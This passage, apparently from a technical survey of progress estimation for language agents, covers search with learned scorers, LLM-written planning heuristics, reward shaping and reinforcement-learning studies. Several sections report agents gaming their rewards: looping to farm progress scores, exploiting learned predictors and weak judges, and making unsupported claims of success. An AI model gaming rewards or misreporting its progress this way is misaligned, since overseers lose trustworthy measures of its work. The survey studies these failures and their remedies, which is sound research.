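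None of the real scorers in the study made tree search significantly better than re-ranking. The best one for database queries was a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B that was given the result of running each query. On Spider, the easier of two query sets, it was 88.5% accurate, and the agent solved 67.5% of the tasks with tree search and 70.3% with re-ranking. On Bird, the harder set, tree search took 266 seconds per question and re-ranking 16. Even with a perfect scorer, tree search beat re-ranking by only 5.2 points on Spider and 2.3 on Bird.

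Checking whether each query runs helped the scorers more than a better search did. In half of a sample of 50 pairs that the untuned CodeLlama-13B misjudged on Bird, it gave the higher score to a query that doesn't run. Scoring every such query 0 raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 78.8%.

The 90% figure applies to the models and search method of 2024. Some newer scorers exceed it on some tasks, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku with 91.5% on GTA. The simulated errors were also random, so scoring the same plan twice could reveal them. A real scorer tends to repeat its mistakes, so 90% accuracy may be too low.

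In later results from Xi and colleagues, beam search did better than best-of-64 selection in WebShop but worse in BabyAI and school mathematics. Both methods used the same trained predictor.

### Why search finds overrated states

A planner looks for the state with the highest score, and a score can be high because the state is good or because the estimator overrates it. The search therefore favors overrated states, and the more states the planner compares, the more likely it is to pick one.

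Suppose every candidate has a true progress of 0.50 and the estimator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score will average 0.64 among eight candidates and 0.73 among 64, although all the candidates are equally good.

Now suppose one candidate really is better, with a progress of 0.65. It gets the highest score about 55% of the time among eight candidates, but only about 22% of the time among 64. A wider search usually also finds more good candidates, which can outweigh this effect, but at some point the extra candidates mostly add chances for error. This may be why the value model that Xi and colleagues tested in WebShop gave worse results when they widened the beam search beyond a certain point.

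Chen, White and colleagues examined individual cases of such failures. On Spider, re-ranking correctly answered 28 questions that tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the scorer had rated a wrong query above a right one. Once a wrong partial query had a high score, the search hardly explored anything else.

The same problem appeared in a method that repeatedly revises one solution and keeps the highest-scoring version. It failed on 37 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly. In 15 of these, it had found the correct query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

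The most extreme case came from mathematics. When asked to correct a program, CodeLlama-13B often added explanations in ordinary language. These stopped the program from running but raised its score, because they shared words with the problem. The agent got 10.2% of its answers correct, compared with 39.4% when it kept its first program.

A world model adds errors, and the search selects for those too. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that opening a drawer will reveal a hot potato. The estimator can score this predicted state correctly and still send the agent to the drawer. If the world model's errors also shift scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, independently of the estimator's errors, the combined standard deviation is 0.14. The highest-scoring of 64 equally good candidates is then overrated by 0.33 on average, instead of 0.23.

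Looking further ahead makes this worse. A world model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets all of a ten-step future right only about 60% of the time. The one-step limit that Shen and colleagues chose avoids most of this accumulated error, but it also hides the benefit of a detour such as the walk to the microwave, which helps only at the next step. An agent can keep errors from accumulating by carrying out one action, reading the real observation and planning again, though this doesn't help if the first action was a mistake that can't be undone.

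### Writing the heuristic once, as code

A language model can write a program that scores states instead of scoring each one itself. This works in classical planning, where the planner has access to the whole state and a formal description, called a domain, specifies exactly what each action requires and changes. Each domain can have any number of tasks. A planner searches for a sequence of actions using a heuristic, which estimates how many actions remain. It serves the same role as a progress estimate, except that lower is better.

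In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) prompted a model with a planning domain, two of its tasks, and example heuristics for two other domains. The model wrote 25 Python heuristics for each domain. A program ran them all on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. The method uses training tasks to select a heuristic, but it needs no progress labels and doesn't change the model's weights.

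The heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote for stacking blocks adds 1 for each block in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of that one. In the earlier task, red is on orange and orange is on blue, while the goal is red on blue and blue on orange. Red is misplaced with nothing on top, so it adds 1, and blue is misplaced with two blocks on top, so it adds 5. The total is 6, and it falls to 2 once the agent has taken the pile apart. A count of the goal conditions met would still be 0 at that point. The heuristic therefore measures progress in clearing the way, which StateFactory's comparison with the goal cannot do reliably.

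The test had 720 tasks from eight domains, most of them much larger than the training tasks. The largest had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes.

| Heuristic | Planner written in | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF | Python | 243 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best of six standard heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Trained separately for each domain | C++ | 371 |
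| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

FF is a standard heuristic that works in any domain. It solves a simplified version of the task in which actions never undo anything. DeepSeek R1's heuristics did better than all the standard ones and about as well as the trained ones, despite running in a much slower planner.

The biggest gains were in Blocksworld and Spanner. In Blocksworld, the R1 heuristic solved 66 of 90 tasks, while FF solved 24 in the same planner. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor and has to pick up enough spanners for the nuts at the end. The R1 heuristic adds a large penalty if the agent has walked past a spanner it needed, leaving a nut without one. This heuristic solved 70 tasks, while each standard heuristic solved 30. In Floortile, the R1 heuristic solved only 4 tasks, while FF solved 10.

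The quality of the model matters here too. When a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 wrote the heuristics, 64.5% of them crashed on every training task, and the selected ones solved fewer tasks than FF.

An overrated state does less harm in this setting because the planner applies the exact rules of the domain. A bad heuristic wastes time but cannot make the planner return an invalid plan.

Writing heuristics once per domain costs much less than scoring every state with a language model. The 25 R1 heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain, and all the heuristics in the study cost about $7. Selecting among them also takes up to 2,475 planner runs per domain, but these need no language model. If a search instead scored 100,000 states with a language model at a hundredth of a cent each, it would cost $10 for one task and $900 for the 90 test tasks in a domain. Corrêa and colleagues instead compare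 their method with one that writes new heuristics for every task, so its cost also grows with the number of tasks.

A second test was less favourable. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on 900 tasks from ten domains. The heuristics written by language models solved 397 tasks, while FF solved 430 and LAMA, a leading general planner, solved 557. On the eight domains that both studies cover, the written heuristics solved 373 tasks in the first study and 278 in the second. The second study gave the model one example domain instead of two, chose among three models' programs by how quickly they solved ten small tasks, and used a different planner. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the first study's results may depend on details of its method.

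Chen, Zenn and colleagues got better results by asking for a program that picks the next action without search. These programs solved 563 tasks, including all 90 in each of six domains, but none in Floortile or Sokoban. Using the training tasks to choose between the program and a search for each domain raised the total to 630. However, some of the programs' plans in the Transport domain had up to 100 times the plan cost of LAMA's, because the programs sometimes chose actions that undid earlier ones.

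Both studies used well-known domains, so the models could have seen solutions in their training text. To check whether this affected the results, Chen, Zenn and colleagues replaced all the names with meaningless symbols. The written heuristics then solved at least three more tasks in three domains and at least three fewer in two, which suggests that their performance doesn't depend on the models recognising familiar words.

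Most language agents can't use this approach directly, because a website or code repository has no formal description of its actions and shows only part of its state. A language model could extract the facts from each observation and pass them to a program. This would replace the embedding comparison in StateFactory with exact rules, such as price limits and counts, but errors in the extracted facts would still lead to wrong scores.

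## Can progress estimates train an agent, and what happens when it optimises them?

Training on a progress estimate changes the agent so that it gets higher estimates, whereas a planner only consults the estimate. How the reward is computed from the estimate therefore matters as much as the estimate's accuracy, because even a perfectly accurate estimate can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

### How a perfect score can reward going in circles

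Suppose the hot-potato task has a limit of 50 steps, an outcome reward of 1 and a progress score that rises by a sixth with each of the expert's six steps. One agent finishes in six steps. Another walks to the countertop, then repeatedly picks up the potato and puts it back until it reaches the step limit, so its score alternates between 0.33 and 0.17. The table shows each agent's total reward under three ways of rewarding progress.

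| Progress reward at each step | Agent that finishes | Agent that goes in circles |
|---|---|---|
| The current score | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Any increase in the score | 2 | 4.33 |
| The change in the score, up or down | 2 | 0.33 |

The first rule rewards the agent again for progress it has already made. The second rewards every pick-up but doesn't penalise putting the potato back. Under the third, each cycle of picking up the potato and putting it back earns a total reward of exactly zero.

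### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a version of the third rule leaves the best policy unchanged. It uses a potential Φ(s), which can be any score of a state. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is again the discount. Training adds this bonus to the ordinary reward. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

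Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final potential is 0, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

The proof has three conditions:

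- The potential depends on the state and not on the policy. For a language agent, the state can include the whole history.
- The bonus uses the same discount as the training.
- The potential is 0 when an attempt ends, whether in success, failure or a timeout. In a task that never ends, a bounded potential and a discount below 1 have the same effect, because the last term shrinks to 0.

The guarantee holds even when the estimates are inaccurate. If an estimator overrates an open drawer by 0.5, the agent gains 0.5 by opening it and, with γ at 1, loses that 0.5 when it moves on. A bad potential can slow learning, but it can't make opening drawers the best policy. The guarantee doesn't cover whether a particular training algorithm will find the best policy.

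### A potential written by a language model

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have a language model write the potential as code. Their method, PRM4RL, trains simulated robot arms in four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the task, the environment and the variables that make up the state.
2. It splits the task into subtasks with short names, such as "Grasp object".
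3. It writes one Python function that works out the current subtask from the state, and another that computes the overall progress.
4. During training, the progress function serves as the potential, and success earns a separate bonus. The policy also receives an embedding of the current subtask's name.

The language model does all of this in one interaction per task, so scoring a state afterwards takes almost no compute, as with the heuristics for classical planning.

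PRM4RL nearly always succeeded on two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright. The comparison methods, one of which has a language model write a reward function for the whole task at once, succeeded less than 15% of the time.

The most useful experiment replaced the shaping bonus with the raw progress score and kept everything else the same. The success rate rose and then fell, while the total reward kept going up. Both versions used the same progress functions, so the fall came from how the reward used them.

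Zhang and colleagues also restate a proof that in Q-learning, which updates estimates of action values after each step, the bonus has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates. Shaping with a good potential therefore speeds up learning, as starting from more accurate estimates would. A good potential is fairly easy to write for the robot tasks because the code can read the state directly from the simulator, but a web agent doesn't have that access.

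### What exact shaping gives up

The third condition causes a problem for GRPO, which compares attempts by their total reward. Suppose an attempt fails with a progress estimate of 0.83. Setting the final potential to 0 subtracts 0.83 from the reward on the last step, so the attempt's total is 0, the same as for an agent that did nothing. A group of failed attempts therefore still provides no training signal when the algorithm compares only totals.

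Three methods from 2026 therefore keep the final score, so the total reward is the outcome reward plus the weighted final progress score. A successful attempt still earns more than any failed one, and if some policy always succeeds, the best policy is still one that does. But when an agent often fails, the total reward can favour a policy that succeeds less often.

Suppose the weight is 0.25. One policy succeeds 20% of the time, and its failures end with an average progress of 0.9. Another succeeds 30% of the time, but its failures end with an average progress of 0.1. Their expected totals are 0.43 and 0.39, so training would favour the less successful policy. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with this weight, the less successful policy can score higher only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

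Keeping the final score also removes the protection against estimation errors, because the bonus is no longer subtracted when an agent ends its attempt in an overrated state. The score therefore has to be right, at least at the end, and the safest way to ensure this is to check the environment.

### Progress from acceptance checks

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures progress directly instead of estimating it. Its main environment is AppWorld, where a set of tests checks whether the agent has left its simulated apps in the right state. During training, ProCredit reruns the tests after every turn and computes the fraction passed. The reward for a turn is half the change in that fraction, so it is negative if the agent breaks something that worked.

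In their example, the user wants the wake-up alarm moved earlier and two other alarms disabled, so the task has three checks. The table shows the advantages GRPO assigns to three attempts based on outcome alone and with the progress rewards added.

| Attempt | Checks passed | Total reward | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the alarm list and stops | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.78 |
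| Moves one alarm, disables one, stops | 2 | 0.33 | −0.58 | −0.35 |
| Completes all three changes | 3 | 1.50 | +1.15 | +1.13 |

ProCredit then adds a second advantage for each turn, based on the reward the agent earns from that turn onwards. In the second attempt, reading the list gets the same credit as moving the alarm, because the same progress is still to come. Declaring the task complete too early gets the least credit. A query that prepares for a useful change therefore gets credit, even though it changes nothing itself.

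The next table shows the percentage of 168 ordinary AppWorld test tasks that the agent completed after training on 90 other tasks. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with final progress in the total | Best outcome-only method | ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |

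ProCredit's lead over the best outcome-only method shrinks from 4.1 points to 0.2 as the models grow. Larger models fail less often, so the checks have less missing information to supply. Even the 4.1-point lead is uncertain, because the runner-up's three runs had a standard deviation of 5.6. ProCredit's 5.2-point lead over plain GRPO with the smallest model is much clearer. On a harder test set that includes unfamiliar apps, ProCredit leads the best outcome-only method by 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points.

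Adding the final progress to the total, without crediting individual turns, gave no reliable gain. Across the two test sets and three model sizes, it was up to 2 points better than GRPO in four comparisons and worse in two. Ma and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from crediting progress to the turn where it happens. In a group of failed attempts, the final progress can help only if it differs between attempts, which was the case in 39% of these groups at 9B and 55% at 4B.

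Discounting later rewards, with γ at 0.95 instead of 1, lowered ProCredit's scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points at the three model sizes. Each extra turn cuts the credit earlier turns get from later rewards by 5%, so the agent learns to finish quickly. On the hardest ordinary tasks, the 9B agent's attempts shrank from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19% to 10%.

The method needs access to the environment's state and several checks that the agent can pass at different times. If there is only one check, or if all checks pass on the last turn, the method reduces to comparing total scores. In ToolSandbox, a second environment, it beat GRPO by 2 to 4 points at each size, but the test set has only 21 tasks, so this gain is equivalent to less than one task.

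### Crediting routes that the reference did not take

If a task has no checks, a reference solution can supply the milestones. Fu and colleagues do this in progressive point matching, mainly for mathematics. A naive version counts how many of the reference solution's intermediate results an attempt reaches, which biases the agent towards the reference solution's method.

Suppose the reference solution has five points, the last of which is the answer. One attempt reaches the first four and stops. Another finds a shorter proof that includes only one of the earlier points and the answer. A naive count of the points reached gives the first attempt 4 and the second 2, so training would discourage the attempt that solved the problem.

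The remedy is to record which points depend on which. Reaching a point also earns credit for every point it depends on, and the answer depends on all the other points. The shorter proof now scores 5. The reward for each segment is the increase in this count, so the rewards of an attempt add up to its final count. Only an attempt that reaches the answer gets the maximum count, so the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward, provided that some policy reaches the answer almost every time.

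The advantage grows with the length of the task. Under an outcome reward, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks as p^(n/2) for n subproblems with success probability p. If the whole attempt instead receives a single reward equal to the fraction of subproblems solved, the ratio shrinks only as 1/√n. If each turn gets its own credit, the ratio shrinks no faster than 1/log n under the paper's assumptions, and grows as √n when the subproblems are independent.

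When p is 0.8, going from 10 subproblems to 40 cuts the outcome reward's ratio by a factor of 28. The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of that ratio, so the agent would need about 800 times as many attempts. With partial credit for whole attempts, it would need four times as many.

For all but the simplest tasks, Fu and colleagues use a prompted Gemini model to identify which points an attempt has reached. On synthetic maths problems, they compare this with a Gemini judge that checks whether each segment is logically consistent. The table shows percentage success rates after equal amounts of training, on problems with increasing numbers of steps.

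| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Prompted judge of correctness | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points reached, each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

The judge of correctness did worse than no intermediate reward, while the judge that compared attempts with a reference did best on the two longer sets. Whether a judge's scores are useful for training can therefore depend on what it is asked and what information it is given. The gain was much smaller on real competition problems, where the model solved 45.9% of held-out problems, compared with 44.1% after ordinary GRPO.

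### Building tasks with dense checks

Few long tasks have intermediate checks, so Hu and colleagues generate tasks together with their checks. A program creates a complete and correct dataset, such as the records of a retail company. It then corrupts files made from this data, and the agent must repair them and produce certain reports. The program has the correct state for every stage, so it can score the agent's work after each turn.

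A stage can't score higher than any stage it depends on, so a correct summary built on a wrong table scores 0. Before a task enters the collection, 14 attempts to game its scorer must all score 0, and the score must rise to 1 along the reference solution. The collection contains 1,170 tasks.

When the researchers ran 24 groups of eight attempts on one of these environments, every attempt got an outcome reward of 0, but progress differed between attempts within every group. After training with the progress reward, a 27-billion-parameter model solved five of a separate set of 18 long tasks (28%) at least once in five tries, up from three (17%) before training.

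They tested the form of the reward on a 9-billion-parameter model. Training on outcomes alone left its average score on those tasks at 0.25, the same as before training. Rewarding changes in progress raised the average to 0.29, and so did rewarding the current score at every step. But the best of five attempts averaged only 0.35 with this second method, compared with 0.40 when changes were rewarded. With the second method, the agent's attempts also grew longer and more of them reached the length limit before submitting anything, a milder form of the circling in the potato example. These differences are small and come from few tasks.

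### Training against a learned predictor

Most environments have neither checks nor a generator that knows the answers, so the reward has to come from an estimate. Choudhury trained agents against such estimates in ALFWorld, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the agent and another as the predictor. His AgentPRM repeats three stages:

1. The current agent makes 10,000 attempts, and their averaged outcomes become labels, as described earlier.
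2. The predictor learns from these labels.
3. The agent trains to choose actions that the predictor scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the previous agent.

Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three rounds. Also using the predictor at test time to pick the best of 16 candidate actions at each turn raised the 88.1% to 91.0%.

The agent's success depended on exploration as well as on the predictor, because an agent can't learn from a good score for an action it never tries. With the first round's agent and predictor unchanged, starting half of the training from states that an expert had visited raised success from 73.9% to about 82%. A prompt that encouraged the agent to try different strategies raised it to about 84%.

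InversePRM replaces outcomes with 10,000 expert demonstrations. Its predictor is a classifier that tells the expert's steps from the agent's own, based on

Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the current agent would take next. This difference is the reward implied for a single step, so training pushes it up along the expert's path and down along the agent's. Success reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% for an agent that simply imitated the same demonstrations. The expert itself, a larger model, succeeded 91.0% of the time.

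In one AgentPRM run, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps and dropped from 82% to 70%, while the process reward that the predictor gave it on validation tasks kept rising. The agent had moved into situations missing from the 10,000 attempts used to train the predictor, and the predictor overrated the agent's actions there.

### Training against a prompted judge

Prompted judges have the same problem, though the best-controlled evidence comes from school mathematics. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. The only reward was a judge's probability that the final answer was correct, rescaled with a few labelled samples. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on 200 held-out problems and the share of answers the judge accepted, before training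 and after 150 steps.

| Agent | Source of reward | Accuracy (%) | Accepted by the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B judge | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B judge | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| 1.5B | Correct answers | 61 → 65 | – |

The weak judges ended up accepting nearly everything while accuracy collapsed. Training with the 7-billion-parameter judge caused no lasting drop in accuracy, but no measurable improvement either. Under the same recipe, rewarding correct answers raised the larger agent's accuracy by 5.4 points on a bigger test set. It produced no measurable gain for the smaller agent, so that agent's flat result under the 7B judge is weaker evidence about the judge.

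Across 12 agent-judge combinations, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less in the end (rank correlation −0.69). Even the best judge was still fooled often. At a threshold that accepted 80% of right answers, the 7B judge accepted 16% of the smaller agent's wrong answers at first and 47% later.

The mistakes the judge accepted were mostly ordinary. In one solution, the agent correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Training made fluent errors more common but didn't produce strange text aimed at the judge.

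A flaw in a judge does harm only if the agent finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures this as exposure, the number of attempts per training step multiplied by how often the agent produces a flawed pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Suppose 1% of 256 attempts contain an unsupported claim of success, and the judge accepts half of those claims. About 1.3 attempts per step then earn a reward for the claim, so the agent makes such claims more often in the next step. Testing the judge alone would reveal how often it accepts these claims but not how often the agent makes them, so both need an audit before training.

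Prompted scores can still train agents well. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), step judgements from general-purpose decision models improved training in ALFWorld and WebShop, where attempts had at most 30 actions. They helped even on tasks that the judging model rarely completed itself. The judgements were good when the model was given the whole trajectory and asked whether each action had helped to achieve the goal. These judges may not be zero-shot, because their makers don't disclose how they adapted the models. Contextual Early Reward, described earlier, also trained a coding agent successfully on rubric scores that agreed only moderately with the tests.

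### How GRPO can magnify a tiny reward

Giving a distrusted progress estimate a small weight offers no protection in groups where every attempt fails. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight, so the estimate alone determines what the agent learns from those groups. For example, if four failed attempts receive progress bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Bonuses ten times as large give the same advantages.

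*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Yu Wang, 2026) shows how badly this can go. Its agents earned a bonus equal to the step-to-step change in how accurately they predicted their next observation, so the bonus could total at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, compared with 10 for success. The bonus resembled potential-based shaping, except that its potential depended on the policy because it scored the agent's own predictions.

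All eleven runs that kept this bonus with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100% while success approached 0, as the agents settled into behaviour whose results were easy to predict. Runs with bonus weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all collapsed. The limit on the total didn't help, because the algorithm normalised the rewards of individual steps. When Yu Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of the agent without the bonus but did not exceed it.

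ProCredit also divides by the standard deviation when it compares whole attempts. The magnification helps there because the checks rank failures by what the agent has actually done. With an estimate, whether it helps depends on how well the estimate ranks failed attempts against each other. RewardPrediction's random failures can't test that ranking, so a low EPIC distance on RewardPrediction is weak evidence that an estimator is safe to use as a reward on hard tasks.

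Rewarding self-reported progress would be riskier still, because the agent could raise its reward by changing what it writes, without changing anything in the environment.

### Which remedies worked?

Retraining the predictor on the new agent's attempts has the best record against exploitation. Choudhury found that the agent's performance levelled off in each round of AgentPRM as it exploited the predictor, and that retraining the predictor allowed further improvement until the third round. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes the same approach in WebRL, which trains its reward model on the current agent's trajectories. The survey lists the robustness of judges under long training as an open problem.

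Choudhury also stabilised training by mixing in the advantage of an older reference policy. Without the mix, success in one run fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. With an equal mix, success rose steadily to 82%, although the reference policy succeeded only 65% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the value estimates for the reference policy came from 70,000 attempts and those for the agent came from 10,000.

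Using several scorers did not help. Choudhury trained a set of predictors on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when the agent began to exploit one of them, but all their scores kept rising. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a related failure with prompted judges. If the judges all underrate a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse such questions. Using a jury of judges doesn't correct this, because combining scores removes only the mistakes that the scorers don't share.

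Better evidence can reduce the scoring errors that an agent could exploit. The survey of interface agents describes ProRe, in which a judge sends a second agent into the live environment to check specific facts before it gives a score. This made the rewards more precise and the trained agents more successful, but every judgement requires extra actions.

Returning to outcome rewards does not fully solve the problem, because agents exploit those too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that checking only the final state leaves room for shortcuts along the way, and lists verifying individual tool calls as a countermeasure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often tool-using agents exploit weaknesses in the evaluation. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained with reinforcement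 learning. That survey treats the gap as suggestive because it comes from one model family and one test protocol.

None of these studies trains the same agent against a prompted judge and a learned predictor until both fail, so they don't directly show which stays reliable for longer. A learned predictor becomes less reliable as the agent changes, and retraining it requires new attempts with known outcomes. A prompted judge doesn't depend on one agent's attempts, but its flaws are present from the start of training and remain as long as the model and prompt stay the same. Users can switch to a stronger model, improve the question or supply more evidence, all without labels.

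Both kinds of scorer need an independent check during training. In the AgentPRM run that went wrong, and in most of the runs with prompted judges, the reward did not show that the agent was getting worse. Regularly testing the agent on a few dozen held-out tasks with trustworthy outcomes would have shown the larger declines early enough to stop training or go back to an earlier version of the agent.
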